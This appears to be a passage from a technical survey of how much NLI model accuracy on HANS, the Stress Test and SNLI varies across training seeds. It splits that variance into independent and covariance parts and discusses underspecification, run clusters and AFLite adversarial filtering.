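Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made little difference except in models near the boundary between those that were good at the mixed combinations and those that were bad at them. The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues all started from the same pretrained model, so different pretraining seeds cannot explain why their HANS scores varied. BERT may have been close to a similar boundary for the subject-object examples and far from one for the passives, but an experiment on an artificial map task can only suggest this.

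### When the changes cancel

The rule predicts the wrong label for all the cue examples so far. Following it more closely helps on examples where it is right, so accuracy on the two kinds of example can move in opposite directions.

Suppose that when a run doesn't follow the rule, it still gets a share $a$ of the rule-consistent examples right. A run's chance of being right on one of them is then $R + (1-R)a$, and the covariance between such an example and one where the rule is wrong is $-(1-a)\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. The size of this covariance depends on what runs do when they don't follow the rule. If they understand the sentences, they get the rule-consistent examples right anyway, so $a$ is 1 and the covariance is zero. The covariance is most negative when $a$ is 0, which happens if they give the opposite of the rule's answer and get all of these examples wrong.

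The cancellation appears if the 1,000-example test instead has 200 examples where the rule is wrong, 200 where it is right, and 600 ordinary examples. Half the runs follow the rule and the other half give the opposite answer. Accuracy on each group of 200 is therefore either 0% or 100% in any given run, but every run gets exactly 200 of the 400 cue examples right. The independent variance is 1.54 squared points and the inter-example covariance is −1.00, so the standard deviation of overall accuracy is 0.73 points, compared with 1.24 if the answers were independent.

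The overlap rules that HANS tests give the right answer on half of its examples, so runs that differ only in how readily they answer "entailment" can have very different scores on entailed and non-entailed examples but nearly the same overall score. Researchers therefore need to report scores for the two groups separately.

An ordinary test set can also hide differences between runs simply because it contains few examples on which the rule fails. Only about one in 1,500 MultiNLI training examples contradicts the lexical overlap rule. At the same rate, the matched development set would contain about seven such examples. Getting all seven right instead of all seven wrong would change accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the 100 BERT runs could have similar MultiNLI scores and still differ widely on HANS.

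However, a single overlap rule doesn't explain every correlation. The two HANS examples with the highest covariance in Zhou and colleagues' ten BERT runs have different labels. "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer". "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager". The overlap rule gives "entailment" for both, so a run that follows it should get the first right and the second wrong. Instead, five runs got both right and five got both wrong.

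This match may be a coincidence. If a model gets each of two unrelated examples right in five of ten runs, the two sets of results match perfectly with probability 1 in 252, and HANS has about 450 million pairs of examples. Some pairs are therefore likely to match perfectly by chance, so the covariance of a single pair over ten runs is weak evidence of a shared rule.

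## Measured correlation across training runs

Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the variation in NLI scores comes from individual examples and how much comes from examples that models get right or wrong in the same runs. They trained eight models ten times each, changing only the random seed. Two were versions of ESIM, and the other six were the base and large sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained language model. In every run, they trained the model on the combined SNLI and MultiNLI training data, then tested it on three standard evaluation sets and twelve analysis sets.

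Over its ten runs, BERT-base's scores varied little on the standard test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points on SNLI and 0.24 on MultiNLI's matched set. They varied more on HANS, where the standard deviation was 1.51 points, and on a test of numerical reasoning, where it was 3.76.

### The two parts of the variance

The numerical test is one of six analysis sets in the Stress Test, most of which alter MultiNLI examples in one way each. Analysis sets outside the Stress Test include Break NLI, which swaps single words in SNLI premises, and EQUATE, which is about quantities and has a natural and a synthetic part.

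For BERT-base, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of each score into independent variance and inter-example covariance. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points. The last column gives the design effect, which is the total variance divided by the independent variance and can be compared across test sets of different sizes.

| Test set | Examples | Total | Independent | Covariance (absolute) | Design effect |
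|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9,842 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| EQUATE, natural | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| SICK | 9,841 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Stress Test, length mismatch | 9,815 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Break NLI | 8,193 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Stress Test, negation | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 15 |
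| Stress Test, word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 22 |
| Stress Test, numerical | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 130 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 230 |

The total variance is the sum of the independent part and the covariance, but the reported figures are square roots, so they have to be squared first. For the hard subset, 0.30² + 0.27² is about 0.16, the square of 0.40. For SNLI, the total is smaller than the independent part, so the covariance must be negative, although Zhou and colleagues report only its absolute value.

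The independent part stays between 0.10 and 0.33 points in every row except the natural part of EQUATE, which has few examples to average over. Covariance therefore accounts for nearly all the difference between stable and unstable tests, and for more than 99% of the variance on HANS.

Correlations between examples can be small on average and still have a large effect. The average covariance of two HANS examples is less than 1% of the average variance of one. But the 30,000 examples in HANS form about 450 million pairs, and their combined covariance makes the score vary across training runs as much as it would with only about 130 independent examples. For the numerical test, the equivalent number is about 60.

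Ten runs are too few to say much about the top of the table. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation lies between 0.69 and 1.83 times the estimate, with 95% confidence. For SNLI, the range is 0.08 to 0.20 points, which includes the 0.13 that independent examples would produce, so the negative covariance may be chance. The positive covariance on MultiNLI's matched set, the hard subset and natural EQUATE could also be chance. The positive covariance on HANS could not be chance, because even the lower limit, 1.04 points, is ten times what independent examples would produce.

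### Strong cues with little covariance

These results sit awkwardly with the idea that annotation artifacts cause correlated predictions. SNLI has strong, well-documented hypothesis cues, and its examples show no measurable positive covariance. The highest values come from sets that researchers generated with templates and rules. (The synthetic part of EQUATE also has a high value, but this isn't a separate case because it includes the numerical stress test.)

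We would expect low covariance on ordinary SNLI examples. The cues usually indicate the correct label, so a run that relies on them usually gives the same answer as one that relies on the sentences' meaning.

The hard subset is a better test because it contains only examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A run that depends more on hypothesis cues should lose more points there. BERT-base averages 91.2% on SNLI as a whole and 81.3% on the hard subset, but the drop is about the same in all ten runs.

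The covariance figure limits how much the runs can differ in their reliance on cues. If one rule covered the whole hard subset, the standard deviation of reliance between runs would equal the square root of the covariance part, 0.27 points. SNLI has many cues, and if reliance on each varied separately, the differences would partly cancel, so reliance on each cue could vary more. With $K$ cues that cover equal numbers of examples, the standard deviation for each cue would be $0.27\sqrt{K}$ points, or 2.7 points for 100 cues. That is still small compared with the standard deviations between runs on parts of HANS, which reach 18 points.

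BERT runs seem to learn SNLI's word cues to nearly the same degree, plausibly because the training data contain so many examples of them. Every run sees all 1,784 contradictions with "nobody is", regardless of order. By contrast, only 261 MultiNLI training examples contradict the lexical overlap rule, so the data provide much less evidence about when it fails. This explanation is untested. A direct test would measure covariance separately for the examples that share each word cue, since an average over the hard subset could hide a few unstable cues.

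### Similar templates or a shared artifact

Zhou and colleagues suggest that high covariance means many examples look alike to the model, which may be exploiting an artifact the examples share. They also offer the simpler explanation that rules and templates produce sentences with similar words and grammar.

Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 training steps and calculated how closely the predictions on two examples rose and fell together during training. Their main visual evidence is a pair of heatmaps of these correlations, one for MultiNLI and one for HANS. The correlations were low throughout MultiNLI, but in HANS they formed clear blocks whose edges matched the boundaries between templates.

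The heatmaps can't be used to tell which of the two explanations is right, because HANS examples from one template share their grammar and also fall under the same overlap rule. The heatmaps also show changes during training, whereas the variance figures compare finished runs.

A comparison between models is more informative. ESIM took exactly the same HANS test as BERT, so the templates were equally repetitive for both.

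| Model | HANS, mean | HANS, standard deviation | Numerical, mean | Numerical, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 49.9% | 0.15 | 21.0% | 1.00 |
| BERT-base | 62.3% | 1.51 | 39.0% | 3.76 |
| BERT-large | 72.4% | 1.78 | 49.6% | 4.20 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.9% | 0.99 | 61.3% | 5.25 |

ESIM scores almost exactly 50% on HANS in every run because it nearly always answers "entailment". The scores of the better models vary more because their runs follow the overlap rule to different degrees. Similar templates therefore produce high covariance only when some runs get the examples right and others don't.

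Three of the stress tests support the same conclusion. Each adds a meaningless phrase to ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The underlying sentences are as varied as those in MultiNLI, and the independent variance is almost the same as on MultiNLI.

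Adding the phrase to the hypothesis lowers BERT-base's accuracy from about 85% to 60% on the word overlap test and 55% on the negation test, with design effects of 22 and 15 respectively. When the phrase is in the premise instead, accuracy is 82% and the design effect is 4. Every example in each test contains the same added words, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. Covariance is high where the phrase changes many answers and, presumably, changes more of them in some runs than in others.

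This favours a shared cue over shared grammar, but it doesn't show that the cue is an annotation artifact. Crowd workers didn't write "and true is true". In the negation test, runs may differ in how strongly they link "not" to contradiction, a known artifact. In the word overlap test, they may differ in how their predictions change with words missing from the premise, or with an odd sentence.

SICK's sentences were also produced by rules, but from a varied collection of captions, and its design effect is 4. Rule-based construction apparently raises the design effect mainly when it gives thousands of examples the same decisive feature.

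### The most correlated pair

Zhou and colleagues illustrate template similarity with the HANS pair that has the highest covariance, 0.278. The premises are "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" and "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager". The two examples have different labels, so an overlap rule can't explain why the same five runs got both right.

The match may not need explaining, because there are only 252 ways to choose which five of ten runs are right. If more than 252 of the 30,000 HANS examples were each right in exactly five runs, at least two of them had to be right in the same five, even if nothing connected them. The most correlated pair that Zhou and colleagues found in a reading comprehension test also had a covariance of 0.278.

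McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs are another reason not to draw much from this pair. Those runs averaged 96% accuracy on entailed examples where the hypothesis comes after a word like "because" or "though" in the premise. They averaged 17% on examples with verbs like "thought" or "said", where the hypothesis isn't entailed. If Zhou and colleagues' runs behaved similarly, an example that half the runs get right would be unusual for either type. The block pattern in the heatmap is much better evidence of correlation than one pair picked from 450 million.

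### Low covariance in ConjNLI

Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied analysis sets and ask researchers to report both parts of the variance. Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) did both in *CONJNLI*, a dataset that tests models on words like "and", "or" and "but". They took sentences from Wikipedia and used a program to remove, add or replace one of the joined phrases. They discarded ungrammatical results by hand, and two experts labelled the rest. For example, "He is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" entails "He is a member of the Democratic Party".

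Saha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI with ten seeds and tested it on the 623 development examples. The mean accuracy was 64.5%, with a total standard deviation of 0.59 points, an independent part of 0.49 and a covariance part of 0.22. These numbers don't quite fit the decomposition, because a total of 0.59 and an independent part of 0.49 leave a covariance part of about 0.33. With either value, the design effect is below 1.5, and ten runs are too few to distinguish it from 1.

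They conclude that the stable results reflect the variety of the dataset. That may be part of the reason, but another of their experiments suggests that RoBERTa answered "entailment" because the words of the hypothesis were in the premise, whatever joined them. They changed "and" to "either-or" in 100 examples, which often changes the correct label. For example, someone who received either a degree in 1967 or a PhD in 1973 did not necessarily receive the degree. RoBERTa's prediction didn't change for any of the 100 examples.

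If every run relies on the same shortcut, the shortcut produces no covariance. A low figure can therefore come from a varied dataset, a model that understands the dataset, or a model that makes the same mistakes in every run. Accuracy helps to rule out understanding here, but the variance figures alone can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

### Choosing a better checkpoint

Some of the instability could come from how researchers choose the final model. They usually save several versions, or checkpoints, during training and keep the one with the highest score on a standard validation set. Zhou and colleagues found that this score does not reliably predict performance on the analysis sets. During training, scores on SNLI and MultiNLI's two sets had correlations above 0.95 with one another, but much lower correlations with scores on most analysis sets. On the numerical test,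 neighbouring checkpoints from the same run could score very differently.

They therefore tried selecting checkpoints using the analysis sets themselves. They split each set at random, used 80% of it to choose the best checkpoint of each BERT-base run, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. This would invalidate a test of generalisation, but it should have helped if checkpoint choice were the problem.

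| Test set | Mean, chosen on MultiNLI | Mean, chosen on the analysis set | Standard deviation, chosen on MultiNLI | Standard deviation, chosen on the analysis set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Stress Test, numerical | 41.1% | 48.2% | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 59.9% | 66.0% | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 80.9% | 81.0% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| SICK | 57.3% | 59.3% | 0.55 | 1.26 |

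Average accuracy went up on most sets, by as much as seven points on the numerical test. The standard deviation fell on five of the twelve analysis sets and rose on the other seven. On HANS it barely changed. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that different seeds produce models that really behave differently, and that choosing among a run's checkpoints will not make the runs alike.

### What 100 runs of BERT disagree about

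McCoy and colleagues used fewer datasets than Zhou and colleagues but ten times as many runs, and reported results for each type of HANS example. These types fall into six main groups, one for each combination of the three overlap rules and two labels. The runs were consistent on five of the groups, but accuracy on non-entailed examples for the lexical overlap rule ranged from 5% to 55%.

That group has 1,000 examples of each of five types. The last column of the table below gives the largest standard deviation that independent answers could produce at the same average accuracy.

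| Type of example | Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 | 1.2 |
| Preposition | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 | 1.6 |
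| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 | 1.5 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 | 1.6 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 | 0.3 |

For examples with swapped subjects and objects, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 0.17, about 14 times what independent answers would produce. Squaring it gives an average covariance of about 0.03 between two of these examples, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.19. The passive examples come from the same kind of template but have an average covariance of only about 0.0001, so template similarity can't explain the difference either.

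On the MultiNLI development set, any two of these runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Only 28% of the examples were labeled correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and just eight examples were labeled correctly in exactly half the runs.

The agreement rate gives a rough check on Zhou and colleagues' decomposition. If a share $p$ of runs get an example right, the probability that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance for that example. Two runs disagree about the label for 6.9% of examples, so the average variance is at most 0.0345. Dividing by the number of examples, 9,815, and taking the square root gives an independent part of at most 0.19 points. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.18 points in a separate experiment with extra training data.

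Some of the 526 errors that all 100 runs made seem to come from the lexical overlap rule. In one premise, Ca'daan left a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrowed Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis reverses the horses, using many of the same words, and no run labelled the pair a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues regard errors like this as more evidence that the models learned the rule. Since every run made these errors, the rule, if it caused them, produced no variance between runs on these examples.

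McCoy and colleagues suspect that the runs differ because many solutions fit MultiNLI about equally well, and the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. They suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

### Two clusters of runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 BERT runs to see whether they had reached separate solutions. They took the parameters of two runs, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and built models in between by averaging them in different proportions:

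$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

When $\alpha$ is 1 this is the first run, and when it is 0 it is the second. If both runs have found versions of the same solution, the models in between should work about as well as the two ends. If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates the runs. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between the two ends:

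$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

Juneja and colleagues used a slight variation, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the path. They calculated this gap for every pair of runs, using the loss on MultiNLI validation examples and no HANS data, and then grouped runs with small gaps between them.

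The runs formed two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. On the non-entailed lexical overlap examples in HANS, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller one 9.6%. The smaller cluster seems to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Its runs tended to do better on examples that target the constituent rule, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't entail "The artist slept". Juneja and colleagues think these runs don't use the constituent rule because they don't recognise "the artist slept" as a grammatical unit.

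So the runs differ both in which rule they follow and in how closely they follow it. A run in the smaller cluster tends to score lower on one part of HANS and higher on another. This would make scores on the two parts covary negatively, and the overall score would look steadier across runs as a result.

The smaller cluster is also less accurate on MultiNLI, at 83.9% compared with 84.4%, a large difference relative to the spread within each cluster, so its runs could simply be worse at the task. Juneja and colleagues respond that the clusters are further apart on HANS than on MultiNLI, but by their own measure the contrast is modest: all 12 runs in the smaller cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the lexical overlap examples and at least 1.0 below it on MultiNLI. The results on the constituent examples are stronger evidence against this explanation,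 because runs in the smaller cluster do better there, which general weakness would not explain.

The clusters also leave most of the variation unexplained. The difference between clusters accounts for about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report. Nearly all the rest is variation within the larger cluster, whose standard deviation is 11 points. Runs at the edge of one cluster also behave somewhat like runs in the other, so the runs are closer to a continuum with two dense regions than to two groups with fixed strategies.

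Longer training probably wouldn't bring the clusters together. Juneja and colleagues also found two clusters when they followed BERT runs trained to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Some runs near the boundary moved to the larger cluster late in training, but those near the centre of a cluster became more settled in it.

RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, did much better on the lexical overlap examples and showed no clear clusters. With BERT, the clusters mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new classification layer on its own before fine-tuning the whole model. The first stage has a single best solution, so every run starts the second stage with about the same weights. However, accuracy on the lexical overlap examples changed only slightly, so the models still relied on the shortcut.

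### Pretraining with different seeds

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained copy of BERT. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining itself with 25 seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model five times. They compared how often two models gave the same answer to an example.

| Test set | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
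| MultiNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailed examples | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The models in both columns have different fine-tuning seeds. Changing the pretraining seed as well lowers agreement everywhere, most of all on the non-entailed HANS examples, where the overlap rules give the wrong label.

Agreement rates describe one example at a time, so they reflect independent variance but not covariance between examples. On the non-entailed examples, two models disagree 11.7% of the time if they share a pretraining seed and 18.1% if they don't. With two possible answers, the average variance of an example is half the disagreement rate, so about a third of that variance comes from pretraining and the rest from fine-tuning.

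Evidence that predictions covary has to come from aggregate scores. Sellam and colleagues report that accuracy on the non-entailed examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. If the seed had changed predictions on thousands of examples independently, the changes would have largely averaged out.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), pretrained BERT-large with five different seeds and fine-tuned each copy on MultiNLI 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched set, but their scores on HANS and the Stress Test varied far more.

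To compare variation from pretraining with variation from fine-tuning, D'Amour and colleagues calculated an F statistic, which is large when models from the same pretraining are more like one another than like the rest. It was 1.7 for MultiNLI's matched set, 5.0 for HANS and 12.0 for the numerical test. With 20 models in each group, these values imply that the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 3%, 17% and 36% of the variance. Five pretrained models are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but fine-tuning clearly doesn't produce all the differences.

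D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Something arbitrary, like the random seed, then determines which of these models it produces.

When the training data favor a shortcut so strongly that the most accurate model has to use it, all runs should have the same defect. Under underspecification, the data leave open whether a model uses the shortcut, so the defect should vary between runs. This distinction fits the results for SNLI's word cues, which all runs seem to use to a similar degree, and for the overlap rule on swapped subjects and objects, where runs differ.

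Runs can share a failure that doesn't improve their accuracy on the dataset. All 100 BERT runs failed on the passive examples in HANS, but this failure didn't help on MultiNLI, since adding HANS-like examples to the training data slightly raised BERT's MultiNLI accuracy. A shared defect can also come from the pretrained model that all the runs start from, or from a bias in the training method.

A model's score on ordinary examples doesn't help identify the runs that generalise well. Across the 100 models of D'Amour and colleagues, the rank correlation between MultiNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Scores on the different analysis sets were also only weakly correlated, apart from those on matched and mismatched versions of the same test, so a run that is unusually good on HANS isn't likely to be unusually good on the numerical test.

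This suggests that runs differ separately on each rule, rather than in a general tendency to rely on shortcuts. If so, the covariance between examples should be concentrated within groups that share a rule and largely absent between groups. The blocks in the HANS heatmap have that pattern.

### Evidence from newer models

The decompositions described here all use BERT or RoBERTa, both released before 2020. Studies of newer models on other tasks report similar differences between seeds but do not split the variance into its two parts.

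The closest parallel is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of a speech language model had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of their training data. On Common Voice, a different collection, the same six runs differed by up to 8.57 points. The range was still wider on Common Voice with a decoder four times as large, at 2.66 points compared with 0.06 on LibriSpeech, but that test used only three seeds, which can easily miss the extremes that six would find.

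*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a model with 35 billion parameters, over 300 times as many as BERT-base. Across three runs of the same fine-tuning recipe, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. But the model wrote its reasoning in Greek in all three runs, and the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

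By contrast, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that many of its models' errors were the same in every run. The outcome changed with the seed on only 6.2% of the test items. Each model got about 40 of 1,000 items wrong, and all nine runs (three seeds for each of three amounts of training data) got the same 18 items wrong. These 18 items resemble the 526 MultiNLI examples that every BERT run got wrong. They lower the score by the same amount each time, and comparing seeds can't show whether they are hard, mislabelled or subject to a common shortcut.

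## Evidence from adversarially filtered and adversarially collected datasets

Nearly every NLI model described so far was trained on SNLI or MultiNLI with the crowd workers' cues left in. If those cues lead a model to answer many examples by one rule, data without them should change how it answers. Researchers get such data in two main ways. Adversarial filtering removes examples whose labels a chosen model, the adversary, predicts easily. In adversarial collection, people write new examples that the adversary gets wrong. Models score far lower on both kinds of data. It is much less clear whether either kind also reduces covariance between examples, and most of the evidence consists of standard deviations over five seeds.

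### How AFLite filters a dataset

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used an early form of adversarial filtering to build *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. A language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. A program then repeatedly replaced wrong endings that simple classifiers identified with ones they misclassified, until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to almost chance. This method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers, which SNLI doesn't have.

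AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, only deletes examples, so it works on an existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training data, then discard that tenth.
2. Run every remaining example through this model and save its embedding, the list of numbers in the last layer before the output. The embeddings stay the same from here on.
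3. Pick 50,000 examples at random, train a linear classifier to predict their labels from their embeddings, and use it to label all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of correct answers among the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but keep any example that scores below 0.75.
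6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the examples that remain. Stop when fewer than 10,000 of them reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

In symbols, the score of example $i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of held-out predictions for } i \text{ that equal } y_i}{\text{number of held-out predictions for } i}$$

In the first round, each training sample leaves out about nine tenths of the examples, so each score is based on roughly 58 predictions. Reducing SNLI to 92,000 examples takes about 40 rounds.

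The ideal filter would find the subset of a given size on which such classifiers do worst. There are too many subsets to search, so AFLite repeatedly removes the most predictable examples and rechecks the rest.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, points in a plane that belong to an inner or an outer circle, so no straight line separates the two classes. The data also included an added feature that revealed the class of 75% of the points. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filter had removed the planted cue and left the real task mostly intact.

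AFLite's success on the artificial data may not carry over to SNLI. In the artificial data, a linear classifier could use only the planted feature. Fine-tuning, however, shapes RoBERTa's last layer so that a linear classifier can predict the label from it. The label is as easy to predict when that layer encodes that one sentence follows from the other as when it encodes the presence of the word "nobody". AFLite therefore removes examples that are easy for RoBERTa, including those it classifies correctly without relying on artifacts.

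### SNLI after filtering

The table compares models trained on all of SNLI, on a random 92,000 examples, and on the 92,000 that remained after filtering. In the last column, the development examples were also filtered.

| | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| ESIM | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
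| Human annotators | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Training on a random sixth of SNLI lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by only about four points, so most of the dataset is redundant for it. The 30-point drop after filtering must therefore be due mainly to which examples remain, not how few.

The human figures come from the five labels collected for each SNLI development example. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above the annotators before filtering and 15.2 points below them afterwards. This reversal alone does not prove that the original score was inflated, because AFLite selected examples that are hard for RoBERTa rather than for people, and that selection would produce some of the reversal anyway. Similarly, if two people each get a different tenth of a test's questions wrong, the second will do far better than the first on the questions that the first missed.

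The fall in the hypothesis-only score to 48.5% is also hard to interpret. The score is still well above one third, which could reflect many surviving cues, uneven label shares, or both. The filtered data contain many more neutral examples than contradictions, so always answering "neutral" would also beat one third. Without the exact label shares, we can't tell how much of the 48.5% comes from cues.

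Repeating the filter leaves a harder set of examples. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on those that remained, almost ten points more than on the same number of examples left by the full procedure.

On MultiNLI, RoBERTa fell from 90.3% to 66.2%, and its hypothesis-only version from 60.3% to 44.4%. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, RoBERTa fell from 93.7% to 77.7%. (The table in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* has these two datasets the wrong way round. The discussion in the paper gives the order used here, which also fits RoBERTa's usual MultiNLI score of about 90%.)

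Some of the examples in Le Bras and colleagues' paper show the filter removing sentences that contain these cues. It removed the contradiction "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill" and a neutral hypothesis that ends "because their brother is playing". One surviving example pairs the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". It is labeled neutral, though many readers would probably choose entailment.

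### Whether filtering reduces correlated predictions

To see how models trained on filtered data perform on other datasets, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples. They trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on the filtered examples, on 182,000 random SNLI examples, and on all of SNLI. They tested the models on the HANS examples for which the overlap rules give the wrong answer, 5,000 for each rule.

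The spread between seeds says something about correlation. On the constituent examples (such as "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor slept"), the models trained on filtered data averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.2 points. If the 5,000 answers varied independently, the standard deviation could be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{5{,}000}} = 0.0069$$

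or 0.69 points. It would be lower still if some examples were harder than others. The observed figure is 22 times as large, which makes the design effect about 488. By the equal-correlation formula, the average correlation between two examples is then (488 − 1)/4,999, or about 0.10.

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other results.

| HANS examples where this rule is wrong | Training data | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Implied correlation |
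|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All of SNLI | 88.4% | 2.2 | 0.005 |
| | Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 14.7 | 0.09 |
| | Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| Subsequence | All of SNLI | 28.2% | 3.4 | 0.006 |
| | Random 182,000 | 19.6% | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| | Filtered 182,000 | 46.3% | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| Constituent | All of SNLI | 21.7% | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| | Random 182,000 | 13.8% | 2.9 | 0.007 |
| | Filtered 182,000 | 38.5% | 15.2 | 0.10 |

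Filtering raised average accuracy for all three rules, even though it removed two thirds of the training data. This is good evidence that filtering weakened the models' reliance on overlap. The evidence is strongest for the subsequence rule, where the 18-point gain is large compared with the spread between seeds. The gain on the constituent examples is almost as big but much less certain.

The table shows no sign that filtering made the answers less correlated. In every group, the spread is wider after filtering than with all of SNLI. Compared with a random sample of the same size, filtering gives a much narrower spread for the lexical overlap rule, about the same spread for subsequence, and a much wider one for constituent.

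Five seeds are very few for estimating a spread, though. If accuracy is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For the filtered constituent result, that is 9 to 44 points, or a correlation between about 0.04 and 0.8. Even the low end is far above what independent answers could produce, so the examples are correlated. But five seeds per side are too few to show that filtering increased the correlation. One standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and 15.2 is 2.1 times 7.1.

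Only two differences pass this threshold, both between the random sample and the filtered data. For lexical overlap, the random sample's standard deviation is 4.2 times that of the filtered data, while for constituent, the filtered data's is 5.2 times that of the random sample.

Le Bras and colleagues also report results on three groups of Stress Test examples, which tend in the opposite direction from the HANS results. Compared with training on all of SNLI, filtering lowered the standard deviation of accuracy from 2.5 to 1.0 points on examples that test word meaning and numbers, from 2.9 to 1.8 on those with distracting phrases, and from 0.8 to 0.4 on those with typing errors. None of these changes is significant by itself. Mean accuracy barely changed in any of the three groups, so better scores do not explain the smaller spread.

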